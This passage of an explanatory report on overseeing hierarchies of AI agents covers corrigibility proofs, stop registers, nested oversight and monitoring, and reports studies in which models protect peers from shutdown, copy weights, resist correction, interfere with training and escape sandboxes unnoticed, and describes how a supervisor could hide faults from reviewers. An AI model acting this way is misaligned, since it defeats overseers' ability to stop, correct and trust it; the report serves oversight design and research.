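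Using models from different companies is not enough to avoid shared errors if the models are similarly capable. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, close to the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. It also raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about harmful content, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three models scored 68.0%.

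Whether voting helps also depends on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested mainly mathematics problems and found that agreement between different models was the best way to select among candidate answers on every benchmark. A model that scored its own answers gained almost nothing. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice law questions was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that err are probably less likely to agree on one.

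A supervisor can make better use of a different model by treating its disagreement as a reason to check, even if other models outvote it. This requires more checks, many of them unnecessary. Before relying on the second model, the institute should plant known errors in some reports and count how many of the first model's misses the second one catches. In the three-checker example, a second checker catches 90% of errors overall but would catch only 47% of those the first missed.

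Specialists given separate information reach more independent conclusions and have less common ground on which to collude. The supervisor then has to count sources instead of votes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules for approving payments, all set to be equally safe. Counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. In the drug programme, if two readers rely on the same review article for the claim that compound 12 is harmless, they have supplied one piece of evidence. However, a specialist with only part of the evidence may miss a contradiction that would be obvious to one with all of it. Someone still has to put the parts together, and in Anthropic's group decisions, a fact known to one agent was easily lost.

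Rewards for reporting can make collusion unprofitable. In the example of the faulty parts, the owner could offer the supervisor $120 for each fault reported, more than the $100 that the worker would pay for silence. But a supervisor who can invent faults would then earn money from false accusations. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) showed in a similar model that the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra when the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. The institute should therefore reward a specialist for reporting another's mistake only if the report includes something checkable, such as the missing measurement. The reward would have to be something that affects an AI system, probably a higher score in training. The institute would also have to spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong.

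With a record of all messages, people can reconstruct how a group reached a decision and gather the hard evidence that a reward scheme needs. Storing messages takes less effort than reading them. The record should also cover actions, because the sellers in the pricing game coordinated through their prices. Even a complete record will not reveal shared errors directly, since systems can make the same mistake without communicating. The drug programme could log every message and laboratory order through software that the agents cannot edit, and have the laboratory head read a random sample of the exchanges between the planner and the analyst. If the analyst has accepted every batch without question, the laboratory head could slip in a batch with a known fault and see whether the analyst reports it.

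## Stopping and correcting a system that has delegated

If the analyst accepts the batch with the planted fault, the director will want to stop the programme and correct it. Shutting down only the supervisor would leave its specialists running, along with any agents they had started.

### Why a stoppable agent may build unstoppable ones

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proposed that a corrigible agent must be willing to stop, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and create new agents only if those are corrigible too. They studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and always picks the action with the highest expected score.

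Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing its work and 10 for shutting down on request, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. If it could disable the button for a 5-point penalty, it would score 95, so it has a reason to do that. If shutting down earned 200 points instead, the agent would try to get itself stopped, perhaps by doing something alarming.

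Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considered an AI that does not care whether people stop it. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, an agent that has taken action *a* and then been stopped receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

*f*(*a*) = (expected work score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does)

In the example, the correction is 100 − 10 = 90, so a stopped agent gets 10 + 90 = 100, the same as if people had not stopped it. It would now lose 5 points by disabling the button.

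The problem arises when the agent creates another agent. Suppose it is about to start a planner, and the small effort of connecting the planner to the shutdown button lowers the value of the work from 100 to 99. An unconnected planner would keep running after the button is pressed, so the designers give that outcome a shutdown score of −1,000.

| | Connected planner | Unconnected planner |
|---|---|---|
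| Work score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total after a stop | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers the unconnected planner by one point, however likely a stop is. A harsher penalty does not change this preference, because the correction grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues proved in general that such an agent will not accept any loss, however small, to keep its sub-agents stoppable, though it would still shut itself down when told to.

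They found a second fault in the correction. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it averages 5 points by just watching the coin. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected work score without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same score after a press, so it gets 10 points however the coin lands. A supervisor with the same incentive might arrange for people to stop it whenever an experiment went badly.

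Designers could instead penalise an agent for its own impact or power. Armstrong has argued that sub-agents defeat this approach too. If the supervisor loses points for gaining control of the laboratory's budget, it can build a sub-agent that takes control of it and pursues the same goal. The supervisor's own powers stay the same, so a penalty based only on those powers does not apply. A penalty for building such agents would have to define what counts as one, and Soares and colleagues warn that penalties of this kind give an agent a reason to search for cases the definition does not cover.

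### Later answers

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt propose *causal indifference*. The agent adds the work score it would get if someone outside fixed the button as unpressed to the shutdown score it would get if someone outside fixed it as pressed. Connecting the planner then scores 99 + 10 = 109 and leaving it unconnected scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent connects it. The agent also has no reason to build the arm, because the calculation fixes the button's state regardless of the coin.

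The proof assumes that such an agent leaves people vigilant, meaning they still notice when they should stop it. Designers also have to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the agent may skip the connection to save effort. Soares and colleagues pointed out the opposite danger, that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

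Holtman argues in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that a suitably designed agent would avoid building unstoppable sub-agents even without a separate rule against it. This depends on three formal conditions, a work goal with no reward tied to the stop button, and some physical precautions in building the agent.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that an agent can have a reason to let people stop it when it is uncertain what they want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 40 points or −60. Acting is worth −10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0, but letting a well-informed person decide is worth 20, because that person will stop the action only if it is bad. A planner with the same uncertainty would have the same reason to let people stop it. That reason weakens as a system becomes surer of its own estimate, or if people often stop the wrong actions.

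An agent could also have shutdown as its goal, as *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) suggests. It would switch itself off if it had access to its own off-button, which makes it a useful tripwire. In a hierarchy, though, a supervisor that switched itself off would leave the specialists running unless its goal included shutting them down too.

Current language models do not maximise an explicit score like the ones in these examples, so the proofs do not apply to them directly. But a supervisor's willingness to stop is not evidence that its sub-agents will stop, so the software that runs the agents has to ensure separately that they do.

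### Making a stop reach every agent

People first need a register of every running agent, with its assignment, its permissions and what started it. The software that launches agents should write each entry, so that no agent has to report its sub-agents. If the literature reader starts five searchers, the register shows five agents under the reader and the reader under the supervisor. An agent without an entry should get no permissions.

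Permissions should also expire after a set time unless renewed, because the earlier rule that they expire with the task does not help if the task never ends. With a 15-minute limit, an agent that a network fault has cut off from the stop order can act for at most another 15 minutes. Shorter limits are safer, but they make it more likely that a failure of the renewal service will halt the programme. The supervisor should not renew permissions itself, since it could then keep its specialists working after the director had tried to stop them.

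To withdraw permissions, the software should first block the creation of new agents, then use the register to find every agent below the stopped one and cancel their permissions. Otherwise, an agent further down may start another during the search. The software should cancel each permission itself rather than rely on agents to pass the order on, because any of them could fail to do so. The register must also show who granted each permission. In the drug programme, the laboratory head grants the planner's permission to order experiments, so a search for permissions granted by the supervisor would miss the most important one.

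People also need a saved state to return to. Anthropic's 2025 research system kept regular checkpoints and could resume from where an error had occurred, because starting again was expensive. If the supervisor misread the goal, people need an earlier checkpoint, from before the misreading. Restoring an agent does not reverse what has happened since the checkpoint. A planner restored to its Tuesday state may order experiments that the laboratory already ran on Wednesday, so it should read the laboratory's log before it does anything else.

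The last requirement is a safe way to leave half-finished work. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. It is therefore better to decide on a safe stopping point in advance and to make simple software or a person responsible for reaching it.

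### A stop order during a laboratory run

Suppose that at 18:00 on a Friday the laboratory head discovers a toxic impurity in the supply of compound 12, which makes the current results worthless. The planner has ordered forty experiments. Twenty-five are waiting, twelve are in incubators, and a robot is filling the plates for the other three. The laboratory head orders a full stop.

| Time | Action | Reason |
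|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The register blocks new agents. | No specialist can replace itself. |
| 18:01 | The software cancels every permission held by the supervisor and the agents below it. | The planner cannot order more tests, and the reader's five searchers stop too. |
| 18:02 | The laboratory's queue finds that the permission behind the waiting orders is gone, and drops all 25. | The laboratory had already accepted these orders, so stopping the planner would not cancel them. |
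| 18:05 | The robot finishes its current transfer, seals the three plates and stops. | An immediate halt would leave open plates of drug-resistant bacteria. |
| 18:10 | The laboratory head has the twelve plates in the incubators destroyed. | The results are useless, and the bacteria still need safe disposal. |
| 18:15 | Any permission that the software failed to cancel lapses. | This covers agents that the order did not reach. |

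The 18:02 step works only if every order includes a reference to the permission that authorised it and the queue rechecks that permission before each experiment starts. The institute has less control over what happens outside it. If the planner had also ordered more of the compound, the laboratory head could only have asked the supplier to cancel.

On Monday, the director can restore the planner from a state saved before it ordered the forty experiments. The planner should then receive the laboratory's log and an assignment that names a clean supply of the compound. If the supervisor had misread the goal, the director would have to restore it too, or it would issue the same assignment again.

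### Steering during a run

Stopping everything is a crude way to correct one instruction. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent could not steer sub-agents while they were running, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. Anthropic expected to let agents work without waiting for one another, but warned that this would make it harder to coordinate results, keep every agent's information consistent and stop errors from spreading.

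People could use a shared forum, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 experiments, to send agents a correction during a run. The correction would take effect only if each agent read it and acted on it, so the forum cannot replace the power to cancel permissions. Anyone else able to post there could also steer the agents.

A correction may not have the intended result even if it reaches the right agent. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could change its sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably. It also could not update every running agent at once, so it ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifted work to the new one. A gradual rollout is sensible for an ordinary update, but after a safety correction it would leave some agents on the faulty instructions. The register should therefore also record each agent's version.

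The drug programme can avoid much of this difficulty by correcting its agents between batches. The laboratory head already has to approve each batch, so people can change the instructions then, before the planner spends more money.

### Do models protect one another from shutdown?

A register and a working stop button don't help much if the agent responsible for reporting a fault hides it to protect another agent. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues tested for this behaviour, which they called *peer-preservation*. They gave one model, the critic, a task that could lead to another agent's shutdown. In one scenario, the critic graded 20 of the other agent's answers, and a low score meant shutdown. In others, it had access to a settings file that controlled the shutdown, or had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The critic also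 had information on how well the two agents had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some critics inflated an agent's grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's weights elsewhere. In most scenarios, they did so more often for agents they had worked well with. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from them by more than 20 points. The replication is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

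Loyalty to other AI systems does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent. Ordinary training did not remove the tendency in OLMo-3-7B, the one small model that the researchers followed through its training. The rates of four kinds of misbehaviour added up to between 15 and 18 percentage points at every stage. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so a developer who tested only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked.

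Models can also interfere with the correction of another model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The judges only had to say whether Sonnet had complied, and the right answer was always "no". When the prompt said that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

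A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, and several often declined to answer instead. Models from other companies made far fewer errors even under the original definition, but Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about surveillance and AI welfare, topics on which Claude models tend to have strong views. In a separate simulation, models managed a training run that would change a model in a way they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though many did so openly. Lynch and colleagues designed these scenarios to find failures, so the rates do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

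A supervisor that reports on its specialists is in much the same position as these judges. The institute should ask it for measurements, such as how many of the planner's orders broke a limit, and the director should decide whether to shut down or retrain the planner. The prompt should not mention the consequences of the answer. This is only a partial remedy, since Claude Mythos Preview still mislabelled 28% of the transcripts when the prompt left out the consequence.

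Models sometimes resist shutdown simply because they are trying to finish a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models, some of which disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be the main goal. The resistance vanished once the prompt specified that shutdown took priority, so every assignment should include that instruction. The thirteen models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, so it is worth repeating in the task itself.

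### The AI Kill Switch Act

Governments may also want to stop an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. According to *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, the agents had built a message board and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress.

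The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company operating such a system would have to offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access
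- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down completely

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring system, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

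Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, since it excludes events during structured testing and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

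The bill does not mention sub-agents. If a company stopped running a model, every agent that depended on the company's servers for that model would stop too, whoever had started it. Agents running on other companies' models would continue, and any orders the stopped agents had already placed would remain in effect.

The institute is far too small for the bill to cover, but the bill might cover the company that supplies its general model. If that company had to stop the model on a Friday evening, the supervisor, the reader, the planner and the analyst would all stop at once, while the laboratory's queue kept running. The company would have to notify its users only as far as practicable. The queue therefore needs to pause automatically when it loses contact with the planner, and the robot needs to be able to seal its plates without instructions from any of the four.

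## Overseeing the supervisor

People can stop or correct a hierarchy in time only if they notice that something is wrong. In the drug programme, most of what the director knows comes from the supervisor, which chose the questions, judged the answers and wrote the report. The supervisor is also the system with the broadest abilities. One objection to such hierarchies is therefore that using narrow specialists only moves the risks of a capable general AI to the top. Ngo raised a version of this objection against Drexler's AI services.

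### Does the risk only move to the top?

The objection runs as follows:

1. To divide up whatever task it receives, the supervisor has to be general and good at planning.
2. It decides what each specialist does, and people see the specialists' work mainly through its reports.
3. If it had aims of its own, it could pursue them through specialists that each do something harmless.
4. People cannot detect such aims in a supervisor any better than in a single general agent.
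5. The hierarchy is therefore only as safe as its supervisor.

A supervisor could divide a harmful plan into parts that seem harmless on their own. For example, it could ask the literature reader to look up how the institute allocates computing time, the analyst to work out which hours nobody checks, and the planner to book machines for those hours, without needing to tell any of them why.

Cogentic's scheduler showed in mathematics that the supervisor does not always have to be so capable. But most research has no proof checker to judge the work, so it usually still needs a general supervisor.

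Defenders of hierarchies reply that one supervisor with few channels is easier to watch than many agents. If 40 specialists communicate only with a supervisor, there are 40 channels to read, compared with 820 (41 × 40 / 2) if all 41 systems can communicate with one another. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) adds a reason to concentrate on the supervisor. When one component feeds many others, its faults reach all of them, but correcting it also protects them all. An hour spent on the supervisor's instructions may therefore do more good than an hour spent on any one specialist's work. However, a misleading message is no easier to recognise when there are fewer messages to read.

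People can also deny the supervisor direct power to act. It could write assignments and reports while the laboratory director and separate software kept the power to order experiments, spend money and start agents. This would limit the damage it could do, even if nobody detected its aims. A single agent that did all the work itself would need all those permissions. The supervisor would still influence people. If it left the evidence of kidney damage out of its report, the director might approve the animal tests without anyone exceeding their permissions.

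The replies hold for actions that pass through a barrier the supervisor does not control, and for results that somebody else can check. They fail when people have to rely on what the supervisor tells them and cannot check it, as the director might when choosing between compounds 12 and 31. In those cases the supervisor's alignment does matter most, and it matters more as the supervisor becomes more capable than whoever is watching it.

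### Nested oversight

One way to oversee a very capable supervisor is nested oversight, a chain in which each system oversees a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | What happens as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
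|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides get better, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | The judge gets better, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a fault that the opponent hid in a program | Both sides get better, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
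| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | The monitor gets better, the opponent hardly does | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer has rating *G* in a game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps.

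The success rates in the table are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of levels for each game. They are low, and they fall further as the gap grows. Even Debate's higher rate of 51.7% is barely an improvement on guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

A chain works only if every overseer in it wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each level. Adding a level gives each overseer a weaker opponent but also creates another opportunity to fail. Suppose the most capable system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The result then depends on whether the game favours the overseer when the two sides are equally capable:

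| Levels | Game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 0.2% |

Four levels of oversight work best in the game that favours the overseer, but in the even game every extra level makes oversight worse. Someone who wants nested oversight should therefore look for a checking task that favours the overseer before choosing the number of levels. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks in which the overseer starts ahead and also gains more from added ability.

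Even a good chain can fail if people have to rely on it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI needs a round of oversight and each round has a 90% chance of success, the chance that every round has succeeded drops below half by the seventh (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

The games differ greatly from real oversight. The opponents were models instructed to play a villain, and the faults they hid in code were often obvious to people. More capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but no better at hiding it from the auditor. Engels and colleagues also treated the levels as independent, and acknowledge that links between them could increase or reduce the errors. The percentages are therefore less useful than the method, which an institute could apply to its own checks by measuring how often a small model catches faults planted by a larger one.

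### How much can people review?

Every such chain begins with people, who can oversee only so much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by creating more work to oversee. Hiring more reviewers may not close it, because a company that can oversee the work may still choose not to in order to save money.

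Azevedo calculates how much review a given level of quality requires. Let *q* be the share of tasks an agent gets right without help, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct when they look, and *t* the target. The share of work that people must review is then at least

(*t* − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) × *c*)

In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors, and the target is 80% accuracy. To reach that target, people must review about 85% of the output (0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65) ≈ 0.85). Reviewing everything would raise accuracy only to about 84% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.65), so to reach 90% the institute would need a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

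Good reviewing can also hide a bad component, which Azevedo calls *masking*. Suppose the planner gets two-thirds of its experimental designs right and the supervisor corrects 70% of the faulty ones. The director sees designs that are right 90% of the time, so the planner looks more competent than it is. If the director then lets the planner order experiments without review, a third of the designs will be wrong. The supervisor should therefore report how often it corrected each specialist, and the laboratory should keep the uncorrected versions. The supervisor's own mistakes can also be masked if the director fixes them without recording them.

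Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before people have to intervene, by dividing its margin above the target by the rate at which quality is falling. If complexity does not reduce quality, a system with a ceiling of 84% and a target of 80% that loses one percentage point a month can run for about four months. These formulas come from a theoretical model that Azevedo tested mainly in simulations, and they assume that reviewers catch the same share of errors however much they have to read.

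*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a reviewer who receives more requests gets tired and starts approving them without proper checks. Sending the reviewer too many requests therefore lets dangerous actions through, as does sending too few, because the software then allows them without review. The safest number is below the maximum, although this result follows from how the model describes fatigue, not from observing people.

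*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, a fault that caused no visible failure. Participants often remained confident after missing one, even when they had seen how the previous round turned out. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly.

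Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Five readers and 2,000 runs

Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 2,000 runs a day, and five people can each read 40. Together they read 200, or 10%, and reading everything would take 50 people. Suppose also that 20 of the 2,000 runs contain a serious fault, and that the readers recognise every fault they see. If software picks the 200 runs at random, the readers will find 2 faults a day on average.

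The laboratory can find more faults by sorting the runs by risk. The software might put runs in which the AI spent money or opened unfamiliar websites at the top of the list. If the top 200 then contain 14 of the 20 faults, the same five people find seven times as many as before. But the other six faults are in runs that looked safe, so they go undetected.

To find out how many faults the sorting misses, the laboratory has to read some runs at random, which means finding slightly fewer faults each day. If the readers take the top 150 runs, which contain 12 faults, and another 50 at random from the remaining 1,850, they find about 12.2 faults a day instead of 14. Over 20 days, they read 1,000 randomly chosen runs and find about 4.3 faults in them, so the laboratory can estimate that the 1,850 runs outside the top 150 contain about eight faults a day.

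If the supervisor sorts the runs, the readers may miss faults it caused, even though it has information about what each run was for. Suppose 12 of the 20 faults arose because the supervisor misread the goal. It would rank those runs as safe because they did what it asked. If it still put 70% of the other eight faults in the top 200, the readers would find between five and six a day. A supervisor that deliberately hid its faults could put all 20 at the bottom of the list, and the readers would find none, fewer than if they chose runs at random.

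The sorting and the random selection should therefore use software that the supervisor cannot edit, and work from the original logs instead of the supervisor's summaries. A separate model can help with the ranking, but it may miss some of the same problems as the supervisor, so the laboratory still needs the random sample.

### When should an agent ask a person?

People would have less to read if agents asked for help at the right moments. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a person. Before each action, the agent decides whether to go ahead or ask, and at the same time the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

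Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting more independently cannot make the person worse off by doing so. One condition is that a single shared measure must reflect whatever the agent or the person gains by changing their own behaviour. Designers can meet this condition by giving both the same reward, which includes penalties for unsafe actions and for each interruption. Another condition concerns the burden that asking places on the agent and the person.

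Overman and Bayati first ran a simple simulation in which an agent had learned a route that now crossed lava. The simulated person did not know the agent's goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The two learned to cooperate near the lava and leave each other alone elsewhere, and the agent reached its goal without a safety violation. Overman and Bayati then trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and the other in the person's role, on tasks with vague instructions, where one risk was giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. This training also reduced safety violations, but no real people took part.

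The game deliberately gives the person no way to override an agent that does not ask. Overman and Bayati wanted to study what makes an agent willing to defer, so their guarantee assumes that the agent's rewards already match the person's. It therefore does not answer the objection about a supervisor with aims of its own. An institute should still have software that blocks risky actions whether or not the agent asks.

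A well-meaning agent may also misjudge when to ask. In *HiL Bench*, models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask a person for what was missing. Those models are no longer current, and extra training made a smaller model noticeably better at asking.

The person's response matters too. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket that the human operator cannot see. The grab is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, and so expects

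0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points

She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking loses them 100 points, so a robot that expects her to approve anyway makes the dangerous grab without asking. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, it would ask, she would stop it, and they would lose 100 points instead of an expected 840. Tong shows that the operator can also learn what the question means over repeated rounds. In the drug programme, the supervisor could give its reason with every question, and the laboratory could track how often its questions turned out to matter.

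Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes a second framework by Overman and Bayati, for a model that its user did not build and does not fully trust. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the framework starts from a cautious default action. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety rules, score both the default and the action the model proposes. The penalty on the proposed action grows with the difference between the two actions' scores.

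Suppose the supervisor's proposal to test a new compound is worth 10 points, while repeating last week's test is worth 6. Three overseers score the two options 0, 1 and 4 points apart, which gives a total penalty of 5. If the penalty counts in full, the proposal scores 5 and the programme repeats the old test. If it counts half, the proposal scores 7.5 and goes ahead. The penalty does not depend on the supervisor's willingness to ask, but there is no penalty if none of the overseers can tell that the compound is dangerous.

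### How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

Many organisations avoid the problem of long unsupervised runs by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. AI laboratories give their own agents much more freedom, including access to the code the laboratories use to build new systems.

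*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice with methods from aviation and nuclear safety. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, modelled a typical leading laboratory from public documents. They treat control as lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a stop order that arrives too late counts as a loss of control even if every system follows it.

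Monitors at both OpenAI and Anthropic review an agent's session after it has ended, and this delay is a weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI uses one of its leading models to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, automated filters pass selected cases to people, who read roughly thirty summaries a week. One reader in the invented laboratory reads more than that in a day. The figures describe different stages of monitoring, so they do not show which company monitors better. But high coverage mostly means that an AI system has looked at the work, and its warning can arrive after the laboratory has adopted the agent's code.

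When agents act in the outside world, detection can take much longer. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* discusses several incidents that came to light in summer 2026, in which models attacked outside organisations during security tests. Detection took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how good controls can weaken without any of them failing. Staff add exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agents produce more code. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the margin for error. A new model can suddenly make monitoring less effective, because the monitor's settings still suit the old one. Because reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, they tend to check whether the two match instead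 of judging the code independently.

The public documents also leave a gap in who is responsible. They name someone who can allow a model to be used before its audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw that permission or pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues could not observe daily practice, and they caution that such people may exist without the companies having said so. An institute can easily avoid this gap by writing down who may halt the supervisor and who takes over when that person is away.

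### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works best if the model needs to write its reasoning down and does not tailor it to the reader. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

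凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For models AISI tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

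In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

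These results weaken the argument that a supervisor with few channels is easy to watch. People can still read every message, but the messages may reveal less of the reasoning behind them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core way of stopping an agent before it causes harm. The reply about direct power is less affected, because a supervisor without permission to order an experiment cannot order one, however well it hides its reasoning.

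### Assessors inside the laboratories

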